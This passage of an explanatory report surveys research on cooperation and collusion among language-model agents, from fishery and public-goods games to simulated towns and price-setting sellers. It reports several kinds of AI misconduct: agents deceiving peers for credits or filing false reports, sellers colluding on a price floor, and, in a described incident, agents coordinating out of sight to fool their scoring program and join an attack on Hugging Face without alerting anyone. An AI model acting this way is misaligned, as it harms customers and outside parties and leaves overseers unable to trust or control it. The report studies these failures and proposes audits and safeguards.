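| Qwen-110B | 3 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4 | 1 | 3.9 |
| Eight other models | 0 | 1.0 to 1.8 |

These models are now old, and many of their failures seem to have come from poor foresight. When Piatti and colleagues asked models one at a time how much to take, even the best chose a sustainable amount no more than 30% of the time. Models that did better on this question also kept the resource going longer, so a model might take less because it understands the resource better, without being any kinder.

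When the researchers removed the discussions for the four most successful models, overuse rose by 22%. In most conversations, the agents had agreed on limits at or below the sustainable level.

The researchers also tried universalisation, the moral test of asking "what if everybody did that?" They added a sentence to each agent's memory warning that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount, which was the correct limit calculated by the simulation. On average, groups survived four months longer and each agent collected 29 more units. The experiment can't separate the effect of the moral question from the effect of giving agents the limit. The limit probably mattered a great deal, because these models were so bad at finding it themselves.

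*Kant-Q* (2026) applies the same idea to learning agents without telling them the limit. Each agent looks for the strategy that would benefit it most if every agent used that strategy. In the fishery, the exact solution is for each agent to catch 10 tons, which sustains the lake for the full year. So asking "what if every agent did this?" can be enough for an agent that can work out the consequences. But the agent also has to act as if the others will do the same, which greedy rivals could exploit.

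### Newer models and harder lakes

In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), the newer models GPT-5 and o3 managed a shared resource without a collapse in any run where all the agents had equal rights. GPT-4o did too, although it had lasted the year in only about half of Piatti and colleagues' runs. This suggests that the newer game was easier, so the perfect scores aren't clear evidence that the newer models are better.

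The same study then gave one agent the right to take everything left in the pool. In one version of this game, GPT-5's survival rate fell from 100% to zero.

Scarcity can have a similar effect. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) let five fishing agents write their own laws, penalise excessive catches, move resources between members and expel one another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three other recent models survived every run in one setting, but two of these four, GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano, never survived in harsher settings.

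Self-government raised the share of runs in which all five agents survived by 22.5 percentage points when fish were abundant, but it gave no such advantage when the lake could not feed all five. The agents proposed laws that would have saved the group, including laws to remove members, and then voted them down. Some people would call this a failure of government, but others would call it decent, since those laws would have saved the group at one member's expense.

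### Reasoning models that free-ride

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, often cooperated less than other models.

Seven copies of a model played a public-goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common fund. The experimenters multiplied the fund by 1.6 and divided it equally among the agents. A contributor gets back only 0.23 tokens for each token it puts in (1.6 divided by 7), so each agent does best by giving nothing. But if everyone gives everything, each agent ends the round with 12 more tokens than if nobody gives.

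Each round, the agents also chose between a group that allowed sanctions and one that didn't. In the group with sanctions, an agent could spend a token to give another member one token or to take three away from it. The agents couldn't talk, and their names changed every round, so none could build a reputation or punish a particular rival for what it did in an earlier round.

The groups behaved in four ways:

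- **Rising cooperation:** DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B, none of them reasoning models, established high contributions and kept them up.
- **Collapse:** o1-mini gave less and less until it gave nothing.
- **No change:** o3-mini, at its low and medium reasoning settings, stuck to roughly the same contribution whatever happened.
- **Instability:** o1-preview, and o3-mini at its high setting, swung between giving and free-riding.

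The ordinary models gave between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, and the reasoning models between 5.4 and 12.6. People in a similar experiment gave 18.3. They relied mainly on punishment, whereas all four cooperative models gave more rewards than punishments, and three hardly punished.

The evidence that reasoning reduces cooperation is weaker than these averages suggest. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, and two of the five results come from a single run each. With o3-mini, average contributions rose with reasoning effort, from 9.3 tokens at the low setting to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high.

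The extra effort didn't earn the o3-mini groups more tokens. At the high setting, each agent averaged about 37 tokens a round, less than it would have got if nobody had contributed or punished. Punishment may be the reason, because these agents punished almost as often as they rewarded. Each punishment removed four tokens from the group, while a reward only moved a token from one agent to another.

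### Better calculation or different training

Later results make it doubtful that reasoning itself erodes cooperation. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared 25 models and found that their cooperation rates differed by up to a factor of 48. Anthropic's four most advanced models cooperated 69% to 71.5% of the time, and OpenAI's two newest small models 1.5% to 6.3%. Which company made a model explained more of the variation than the model's size, generation or ability to reason. The free-riding that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues saw could therefore be due more to how OpenAI trained its early reasoning models than to reasoning.

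The games also give selfish agents different incentives. A selfish agent that thinks ahead has some reason to leave fish in the lake, because it will be fishing there next month. It has much less reason to give in the public-goods game, where names change. If models got better at calculating and nothing else about them changed, one would expect them to cooperate more at the lake and less in the public-goods game.

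*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) fits this explanation. It tested Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 as reasoning models. They responded more strongly to a partner's strategy than non-reasoning models did, and ignored the partner's displays of emotion. In a game where cooperating was also the best selfish choice, they cooperated every time, though the study ran each condition only once. They differed in the last round, where a selfish player would defect.

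These explanations are compatible. Testing the same new models in both the fishery and the public-goods game would help show how much each contributes.

### One defection and a long memory

Cooperation between two models can break down even when both start well. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023, journal version 2025), Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 defected for the rest of a repeated prisoner's dilemma after its partner defected once.

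GPT-4's continued defection may be exploitation rather than the permanent retaliation it resembles. If the partner goes back to cooperating whatever GPT-4 does, GPT-4 scores more by continuing to defect than by returning to cooperation.

GPT-4 also had trouble when two players wanted to make the same choice but each preferred a different option. A fair solution is to alternate between the two options, but GPT-4 failed to coordinate with a partner that did so. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), coordination improves when a model first predicts its partner's move.

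*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) tested language models in an Axelrod-style tournament against 240 classical strategies. The models matched or beat the best of these, including tit-for-tat, but adapted less well than people did when the conditions of the game changed.

*The Memory Curse* (2026) found that a longer memory can reduce cooperation, even though reciprocity depends on remembering what a partner did. When the small OpenAI model GPT-OSS-20B answered without explicit reasoning, it cooperated in 99% of prisoner's dilemma rounds if it saw one past round, but in only 25% if it saw 80. Three other models cooperated almost every time, however much history they saw. The decline in GPT-OSS-20B was erratic and varied a lot between runs, so it doesn't look like a consistent policy of revenge.

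### Handing strategies on

Developers replace models and restart agents, so cooperation may also have to last from one generation of agents to the next. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), by Vallinder and Hughes, studied this with a game in which agents give to one another.

Each agent starts with 10 units. In every round, the program pairs agents at random, and one of each pair decides how much to give the other, who receives twice that amount. Giving increases the group's total but leaves the giver with less. The giver can gain only if its giving leads others to give to it later, which is possible because donors see information about the recipient's past behaviour.

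After the game, the higher-scoring half of the agents survive. New agents replace the rest and write their own strategies after reading advice from the survivors. An agent that gives too freely may therefore score too low to survive.

Over ten generations of selection, giving increased among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, decreased among those running on GPT-4o, and did not reliably increase among those running on Gemini 1.5. All three groups had the same rules and the same instruction to finish with as many units as possible.

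But selection may not be the cause. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) points out that new agents don't copy the survivors' strategies exactly. If Claude tends to make strategies slightly more generous when it rewrites them, giving will rise over the generations even if the survivors are no more generous than the rest. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledged that they couldn't rule this out. A control group with randomly chosen survivors would help settle the question.

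### Conventions and the minorities that overturn them

Groups of agents can also develop shared habits that nobody designed. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), Ashery and colleagues repeatedly paired agents and rewarded them if both chose the same name for something. Although each agent saw only its own recent meetings, populations settled on one name without a leader. They also favoured some names even when individual agents had no preference.

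The researchers then added agents that always used a different name. These agents failed to change the convention when they were a small minority, but overturned it when their group exceeded a critical size, which differed between models.

A simple example shows why there is a threshold. Suppose each ordinary agent remembers its last five meetings and uses whichever name it heard most. If 10% of agents always use a new name, an ordinary agent hears that name at least three times in five meetings only about 1% of the time, so the old name survives. If 25% always use it, this happens about 10% of the time. The agents that switch then use the new name too, raising its share of meetings to about 33%. At that share, 20% of ordinary agents switch, which raises the share further, and this continues until nearly everyone has switched. Centola and colleagues had earlier found a tipping point of about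 25% in an experiment with people.

A naming convention is easier to keep than a norm of restraint, because nobody gains by using the wrong name. Agents that share a lake gain by overfishing, so a smaller minority might be enough to overturn their fishing limit than to overturn a naming convention. But a determined minority could also bring restraint to a group that lacks it.

### Five simulated towns

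The longest experiments put agents in a simulated town for weeks. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes one by the start-up Emergence, in which five towns of ten agents each ran for 15 days. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. In the company's later simulation of seven worlds, agents voted to "kill" a peer.

The agents had more than 120 tools, including ones for voting and arson. The rules prohibited theft, violence and deception, but the software allowed agents to break them. Agents had to earn energy and died if they ran out. They could pass laws or remove one another with 70% of the vote. The crime counts in the table come from *EMERGENCE WORLD*, Emergence AI's own summary, where a crime is a punch, a theft or an act of arson.

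| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 |

The two towns that died out did so for different reasons. Grok's agents committed 183 crimes in about four days before their town ended. GPT-5-mini's agents hardly harmed one another but failed to do what was necessary to stay alive, so of the two, only Grok's town is evidence about conflict.

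Claude's town was orderly, but its agents sometimes deceived each other. Akkil and colleagues checked agents' claims against their credit records and confirmed 18 cases of deception there, more than in any other town. Typically, an agent that still had credits told its neighbours that it had run out and would shut down unless they sent some. The agents also approved almost everything they voted on, with 98% of votes in favour.

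Emergence's boldest conclusion is that peaceful Claude agents took up intimidation and theft in the mixed town. The paper counts three violations by two Claude agents in 8,168 actions. Grok agents changed much more, with violations in 4.6% of actions in their own town and 0.4% in the mixed one, so mixing may have improved the behavior of more agents than it worsened.

Even that is uncertain, because agents running on the same model behaved so differently. Two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 violations in the paper's breakdown of the mixed town, while a third committed three. (The company's summary gives a total of 352 without explaining the difference.) Akkil and colleagues suggest that crime in the mixed town levelled off because the agents had developed some restraint or because the behaviour had run its course. The company's summary gives a simpler explanation,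 that seven of the ten agents had died.

Emergence ran each town several times and says the broad outcomes were consistent, but its figures come from one run per town. It also used cheaper models rather than each developer's best. The study is good evidence that identical rules can produce very different societies and that lying can be widespread in a town without violence. It can't show which developer's models are safest, or that mixing models makes them behave worse.

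### What breaks cooperation most reliably

A greedy newcomer harms a group but doesn't always destroy it. Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents settle into a routine for three months, then added a fifth told to maximise its own profit. The number of runs that lasted the year fell from 8 in 15 to 5 in 15, which could be chance, but the average catch fell by almost half. In one run, the others persuaded the newcomer to take less. A group that can expel members might do better, unless the newcomer uses that power first, as some agents did by filing false reports in Ye and Steinhardt's fishery.

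There is less evidence on groups that mix different models. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) found that models cooperated more when their internal workings were similar, so mixed groups may start at a disadvantage. But in Emergence's study, the mixed town outlasted two of the four single-model towns.

Losing memory seems less dangerous than one might expect. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 87% of the time with no history, far more than when it saw 80 rounds of history. That may not hold against partners who exploit an agent that forgets.

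Cooperation failed most severely and consistently when the stakes rose, either because the resource could no longer support everyone or because one agent could take all of it. Under these conditions, some recent models went from surviving every run to surviving none. Similarly, the learning agents that gathered apples attacked one another when apples became scarce. No experiment here compared all four dangers in the same game, so the ranking is tentative. But a developer that tests a group of agents only while resources are plentiful is likely to overestimate how well they will cooperate when resources run short.

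## When does peace between agents become collusion?

Agents have to communicate, trust one another and make concessions to end a fight. Sellers need the same abilities to fix prices, as do agents that work together against their principals. A developer that improves these abilities to prevent turf wars may therefore make collusion easier.

Choosing well-behaved agents doesn't remove the problem. Anderson cites Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, who show that a group of agents can be incorrigible even when each agent is corrigible, meaning willing to let people correct it or shut it down. He also cites Shen and colleagues, who found that organisations of AI agents often behaved less ethically than the underlying model did alone.

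### A price floor by round 3

Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a Bertrand game, in which sellers set prices and customers buy from whoever is cheapest. Each agent paid the same wholesale price and aimed to maximise its own profit.

When the sellers had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once. In the first round, one wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would serve which part of the market. By round 3, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Sellers without a direct channel read one another's prices on a public listings board and matched them to the penny.

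A price floor gives every seller a reason to cheat. Suppose the wholesale price is 10 and 60 customers will each pay up to 16 for one item. If three sellers all charge 16, each sells 20 items and makes 120. A seller that cuts its price to 15.99 gets all 60 customers and makes 359.40. The others then have to cut their prices too, and the cuts continue until everyone charges barely more than 10 and makes almost nothing.

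The floor can last only if the sellers expect to keep meeting. Suppose any cut sets off a permanent price war. With three sellers, one who cuts its price makes almost 360 once instead of 120 every round, so cheating earns less if the game lasts at least three rounds on average. With eight sellers, each makes only 45 a round from the cartel, so the game has to last at least eight rounds on average to deter cheating. Larger groups should find collusion harder, but Anthropic doesn't say whether they did. A public board helps the sellers maintain the floor, because they can match a price cut before many customers have switched.

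Matching prices don't prove collusion, though. Sellers with the same costs would also charge the same price under fierce competition, about 10.01 in this example. The better test is how far the price stays above cost, but Anthropic doesn't report this, name the models or say how many games it ran. The result is still plausible, because much simpler programs have done something similar. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes a 2020 simulation by Calvano and colleagues in which learning agents kept prices above the competitive level, even though they couldn't communicate and nobody had programmed them to collude.

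### Who gains from the fight

To the agents, a price war and a turf war are much the same problem, because all of them would do better if they stopped fighting. An agent that has learned to recognise such a situation, propose a limit and check that others keep to it can do so in either kind of war.

Outsiders benefit from some conflicts between agents but not others. In the pricing example, a price war cuts the sellers' total profit from 360 to 0.60, and customers save exactly what the sellers lose. When two agents flood the server queue, their total falls from 6 jobs a minute to 2, and nobody else gets the missing 4. Sabotage in a shared codebase is also pure waste.

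The sellers' payoffs don't include effects on customers, so an agent that considers only those payoffs can't tell collusion from harmless peace. It has to know that some rivalries benefit people outside them. Language models seem to know this, since Claude Fable 5 called price-fixing illegal before doing it. But an instruction to maximise profit gives an agent no reason to act on that knowledge.

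### Norms on a message board

Agents can also develop careful rules for getting along while doing harm as a group. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents found a way to communicate during a cybersecurity test, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

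Many of the agents had tasks that were, by mistake, impossible to complete honestly, and they divided up the work of finding ways to fool the program that would score them. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes a "sprawling hierarchy", though it was a loose one, because even the agent that handed out hundreds of assignments sent only about 10% of the board's total while it was active.

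The agents also developed norms for things they shared. An agent could claim ownership of something, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. In one team, only agent B was supposed to change a certain file. When the file disappeared and B didn't respond, agent D had a spare copy but hesitated to break the rule. It looked up what a teammate had done in a similar case, announced a countdown, and restored the file only after nobody objected. B later thanked D. This resembles the ownership convention in animal contests, but adds a procedure for when the owner is absent.

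The norms didn't always work. One agent announced a risky plan and gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto it. Some agents ignored requests to hold off, and another suspected a reckless or malicious colleague when it found its work overwritten. After cases of mistaken identity, at least 19 agents adopted digital signatures so that others could check who had written a message.

Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of free-riding. Agents shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and some gave up their own runs so that the group could learn from an experiment. Recruiters looked for agents with little computing budget left and sometimes pressured them. One agent promised to take part, then tried to delay by two hours, but gave in after another told it to honour its commitment.

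Volunteering was less selfless than it sounds, because many volunteers believed they had already lost any chance of a good score and so had little to give up. The agent that first proposed one kind of experiment backed out of running one itself because it judged the risk to its task too high. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour found that 97 wanted information about the scoring program, while only 21 showed an interest in helping peers, strengthening the group or returning favours. These figures are rough, since Wijk and colleagues had no time to check the classifications carefully.

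The norms mostly protected the agents from one another. In one exception, an agent asked the group's permission to email a researcher for access to data. Another vetoed the idea as manipulation, and the first obeyed. But agents often recognised that the attack on Hugging Face was outside their task and carried on anyway. A search of the transcripts found only three to six agents that had considered alerting a human, and none tried to.

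### Why the agents helped one another

OpenAI and Redwood Research both think that training agents as subagents, which work under a managing agent, may lead to unsanctioned coordination. An agent that has learned to follow other agents' instructions might also obey a stranger on a message board. Redwood wrote its post without access to OpenAI's data.

*Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize* instead proposes that the cause was OpenAI rewarding agents for their group's results. Suppose five agents work on hard tasks, and each agent's reward is the group's total number of correct answers. One agent has a 20% chance of solving its own task, but by giving up it can raise the chances of the other four by 10 percentage points each. If it gives up, the group loses 0.2 correct answers on average and gains 0.4, so training would favour the sacrifice. If the agent's reward depended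 only on its own answer, it would lose 0.2 and gain nothing by giving up. An agent trained on group rewards might keep making sacrifices in a test where agents don't share a score.

The post quotes OpenAI as saying that it trains agents to communicate while working on the same task, and that it thinks the unsanctioned collaboration grew out of this training. The statement fits both explanations because it doesn't specify how OpenAI divided the reward.

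A reader's reply to the post suggests a way to tell the two explanations apart. If the agents had learned to obey, their sacrifices should come after orders or pressure. If they had learned from group rewards, their sacrifices should depend on how much the group stood to gain. The message board has examples of both. Costly sacrifices often came after pressure from recruiters, but agents started some of the earliest experiments on their own and described them as altruistic.

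The agents may also have been imitating people. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of teamwork, loyalty and appeals to keep promises. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra, one of the investigators, writes that the agents pressed one another to make sacrifices "in a very human way". *Liquid intelligence* rejects the related idea that the cooperation was a side effect of aligning AI with human values, on the grounds that the agents didn't cooperate with the people who ran the company. This doesn't count much against imitation, since people are often loyal to colleagues at the expense of outsiders.

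It is harder to explain why Anthropic's models, which also learned from human writing, coordinated much less smoothly when they built a game together. But the difference between the companies may be smaller than it seems. Anderson notes that the UK AI Security Institute found copies of Mythos 5 coordinating across separate test runs.

*Liquid intelligence* also discusses the possibility that copies of one model cooperate because each can expect the other to do the same. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation, one internal model did produce most of the activity, while GPT-5.6 Sol produced roughly 5%. But the copies in Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma defected together, so similarity alone isn't enough to produce cooperation.

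Some form of group training is the most likely cause, given OpenAI's statement. Anderson expects that rewarding each agent for its own contribution would encourage free-riding and false claims of credit, so it wouldn't be an easy fix.

### Informers, audits and market design

Human institutions have long experience with cartels. Besides imposing fines, many competition authorities promise immunity to the first member that confesses. Idowu and colleagues give the example of the truck manufacturer MAN, which avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a European cartel. The fines in that case came to €2.93 billion. Promising immunity puts cartel members in a prisoner's dilemma, and outsiders benefit when the members betray one another.

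Banerjee (2023) adapted the idea to pricing programs. The platform promises to make up the lost revenue of the first seller to cut its price, but only if the others then cut theirs to punish it. In the pricing example, fear of a price war keeps the three sellers' prices at 16. Once the platform promises to cover the losses from one, each seller has a reason to be the first to undercut the others. In theory, the cartel collapses and the platform never has to pay.

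Immunity is less useful when agents don't know they are in a cartel. An agent that learned by trial and error to match prices may have no agreement to confess. Agents might also file false reports, as they did in Ye and Steinhardt's experiment, or take turns colluding and confessing to collect the rewards.

Immunity may also fail to persuade some agents. It appeals to those that put their own score first, but on the message board, some of the OpenAI agents gave up their own scores for the group. Of the few that considered alerting a human, some thought it wasn't their task and others saw no way to do it. A developer could at least give every agent a way to reach a person.

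Auditors can find evidence of collusion without a confession by looking for patterns that are rare under competition, such as bidders taking turns winning. When the agents are software, auditors can also replay the market without the communication channel and see whether the behaviour changes. In Anthropic's game, this test alone could have misled an auditor, because the sellers matched prices even without a channel. The auditor would also have had to hide the public prices.

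Automatic penalties can also miss collusion. In a simulation by Chica and colleagues, a penalty for charging more than the market average nearly eliminated collusion between learning agents. It would discourage any seller from raising its price first. But if all the sellers collude and charge the same price, none is above the average, so none is penalized.

Market designers try to keep cartels from forming. In a sealed-bid auction, a cartel member can undercut the others before they notice. The European Commission made container shipping companies stop publishing non-binding price plans because these let the companies signal their intentions to each other. New competitors can help too. Three French mobile operators avoided offering low-cost plans until a fourth, Free Mobile, entered the market in 2012.

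A platform for AI agents could likewise delay price information and admit agents built on different models. Idowu and colleagues cite a study by Keppo and colleagues in which language-model agents colluded less when there were more of them and when they were more varied. However, customers need prices to compare sellers, and agents that can't communicate will find it harder to arrange a truce.

### Copies and false names

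Most of these measures depend on knowing which agent is which and who owns it. A developer could change a penalised model by 1% and release it as a new one. If agents can escape punishment this way, they have little reason to confess in exchange for immunity. An owner that secretly ran several sellers could have one confess and receive immunity while the others kept colluding.

New competitors do little good if they are copies of the sellers already in the market, since they will probably choose the same prices. Copies also make an auditor's job harder, because they can arrive at the same price independently and look like a cartel.

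Lasting names let agents build the reputations that support restraint, but they also let a cartel recognise and punish members who cheat. Idowu and colleagues suggest pseudonyms that change over time, so that stable partnerships can't form. A platform could do this and still keep a private record of each agent's owner for audits and penalties. Even then, agents might recognise one another by how they write or set prices.

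### Telling a truce from a cartel

A ban on all agreements between agents would also prevent truces. It is more useful to ask whom an agreement harms, whether the agents' principals can see it, and whether those principals would accept it. Readers can try these questions on the sellers' price floor and on the truce in which Mythos 5 agents let a performance contest decide who kept the codebase.

Each agreement should be compared with what people would have had without it. Customers would have had lower prices without the price floor. The truce left the Go and TypeScript users without the versions they had asked for, but they would have faced more sabotage if the agents had not agreed to it.

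Agents often left their truces where their users could find them, while the sellers agreed on their price floor in private. Secrecy is a warning sign of collusion, but openness is only weak evidence against it. The sellers matched prices even though anyone could see those prices on the public board. A user can also read an agreement and miss what is wrong with it. The Rust agent proposed its contest openly but noted only in its private reasoning that Rust would probably win.

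The shops' owners might welcome a price floor. A test that counted only the principals' approval would let many cartels pass, so it also has to count the approval of anyone the agreement could harm. No customer would agree to pay 16 for something that would cost 10.01 under competition. The Go and TypeScript users would probably have welcomed an end to the sabotage but might have objected to the contest.

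The truce therefore combines two agreements that should be treated differently. The agents can stop sabotaging one another immediately, because stopping harms nobody. They should wait for the users' approval before giving the codebase to the Rust agent, or at least keep the handover reversible until the users reply. The price floor has no harmless part, because the sellers' restraint itself costs customers money.

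An agent could apply these tests before agreeing to anything, but it might judge itself too favourably, as Fable 5 did when it described price-fixing as market stabilisation. A platform could instead require agents to record every agreement where their principals and a regulator can read it, and treat an unrecorded one as a breach. Some companies that bid for contracts already have to certify that they haven't consulted their competitors, and a false certificate makes them easier to prosecute. A register wouldn't catch sellers that match prices without an agreement, so someone would still have to compare their prices with their costs.
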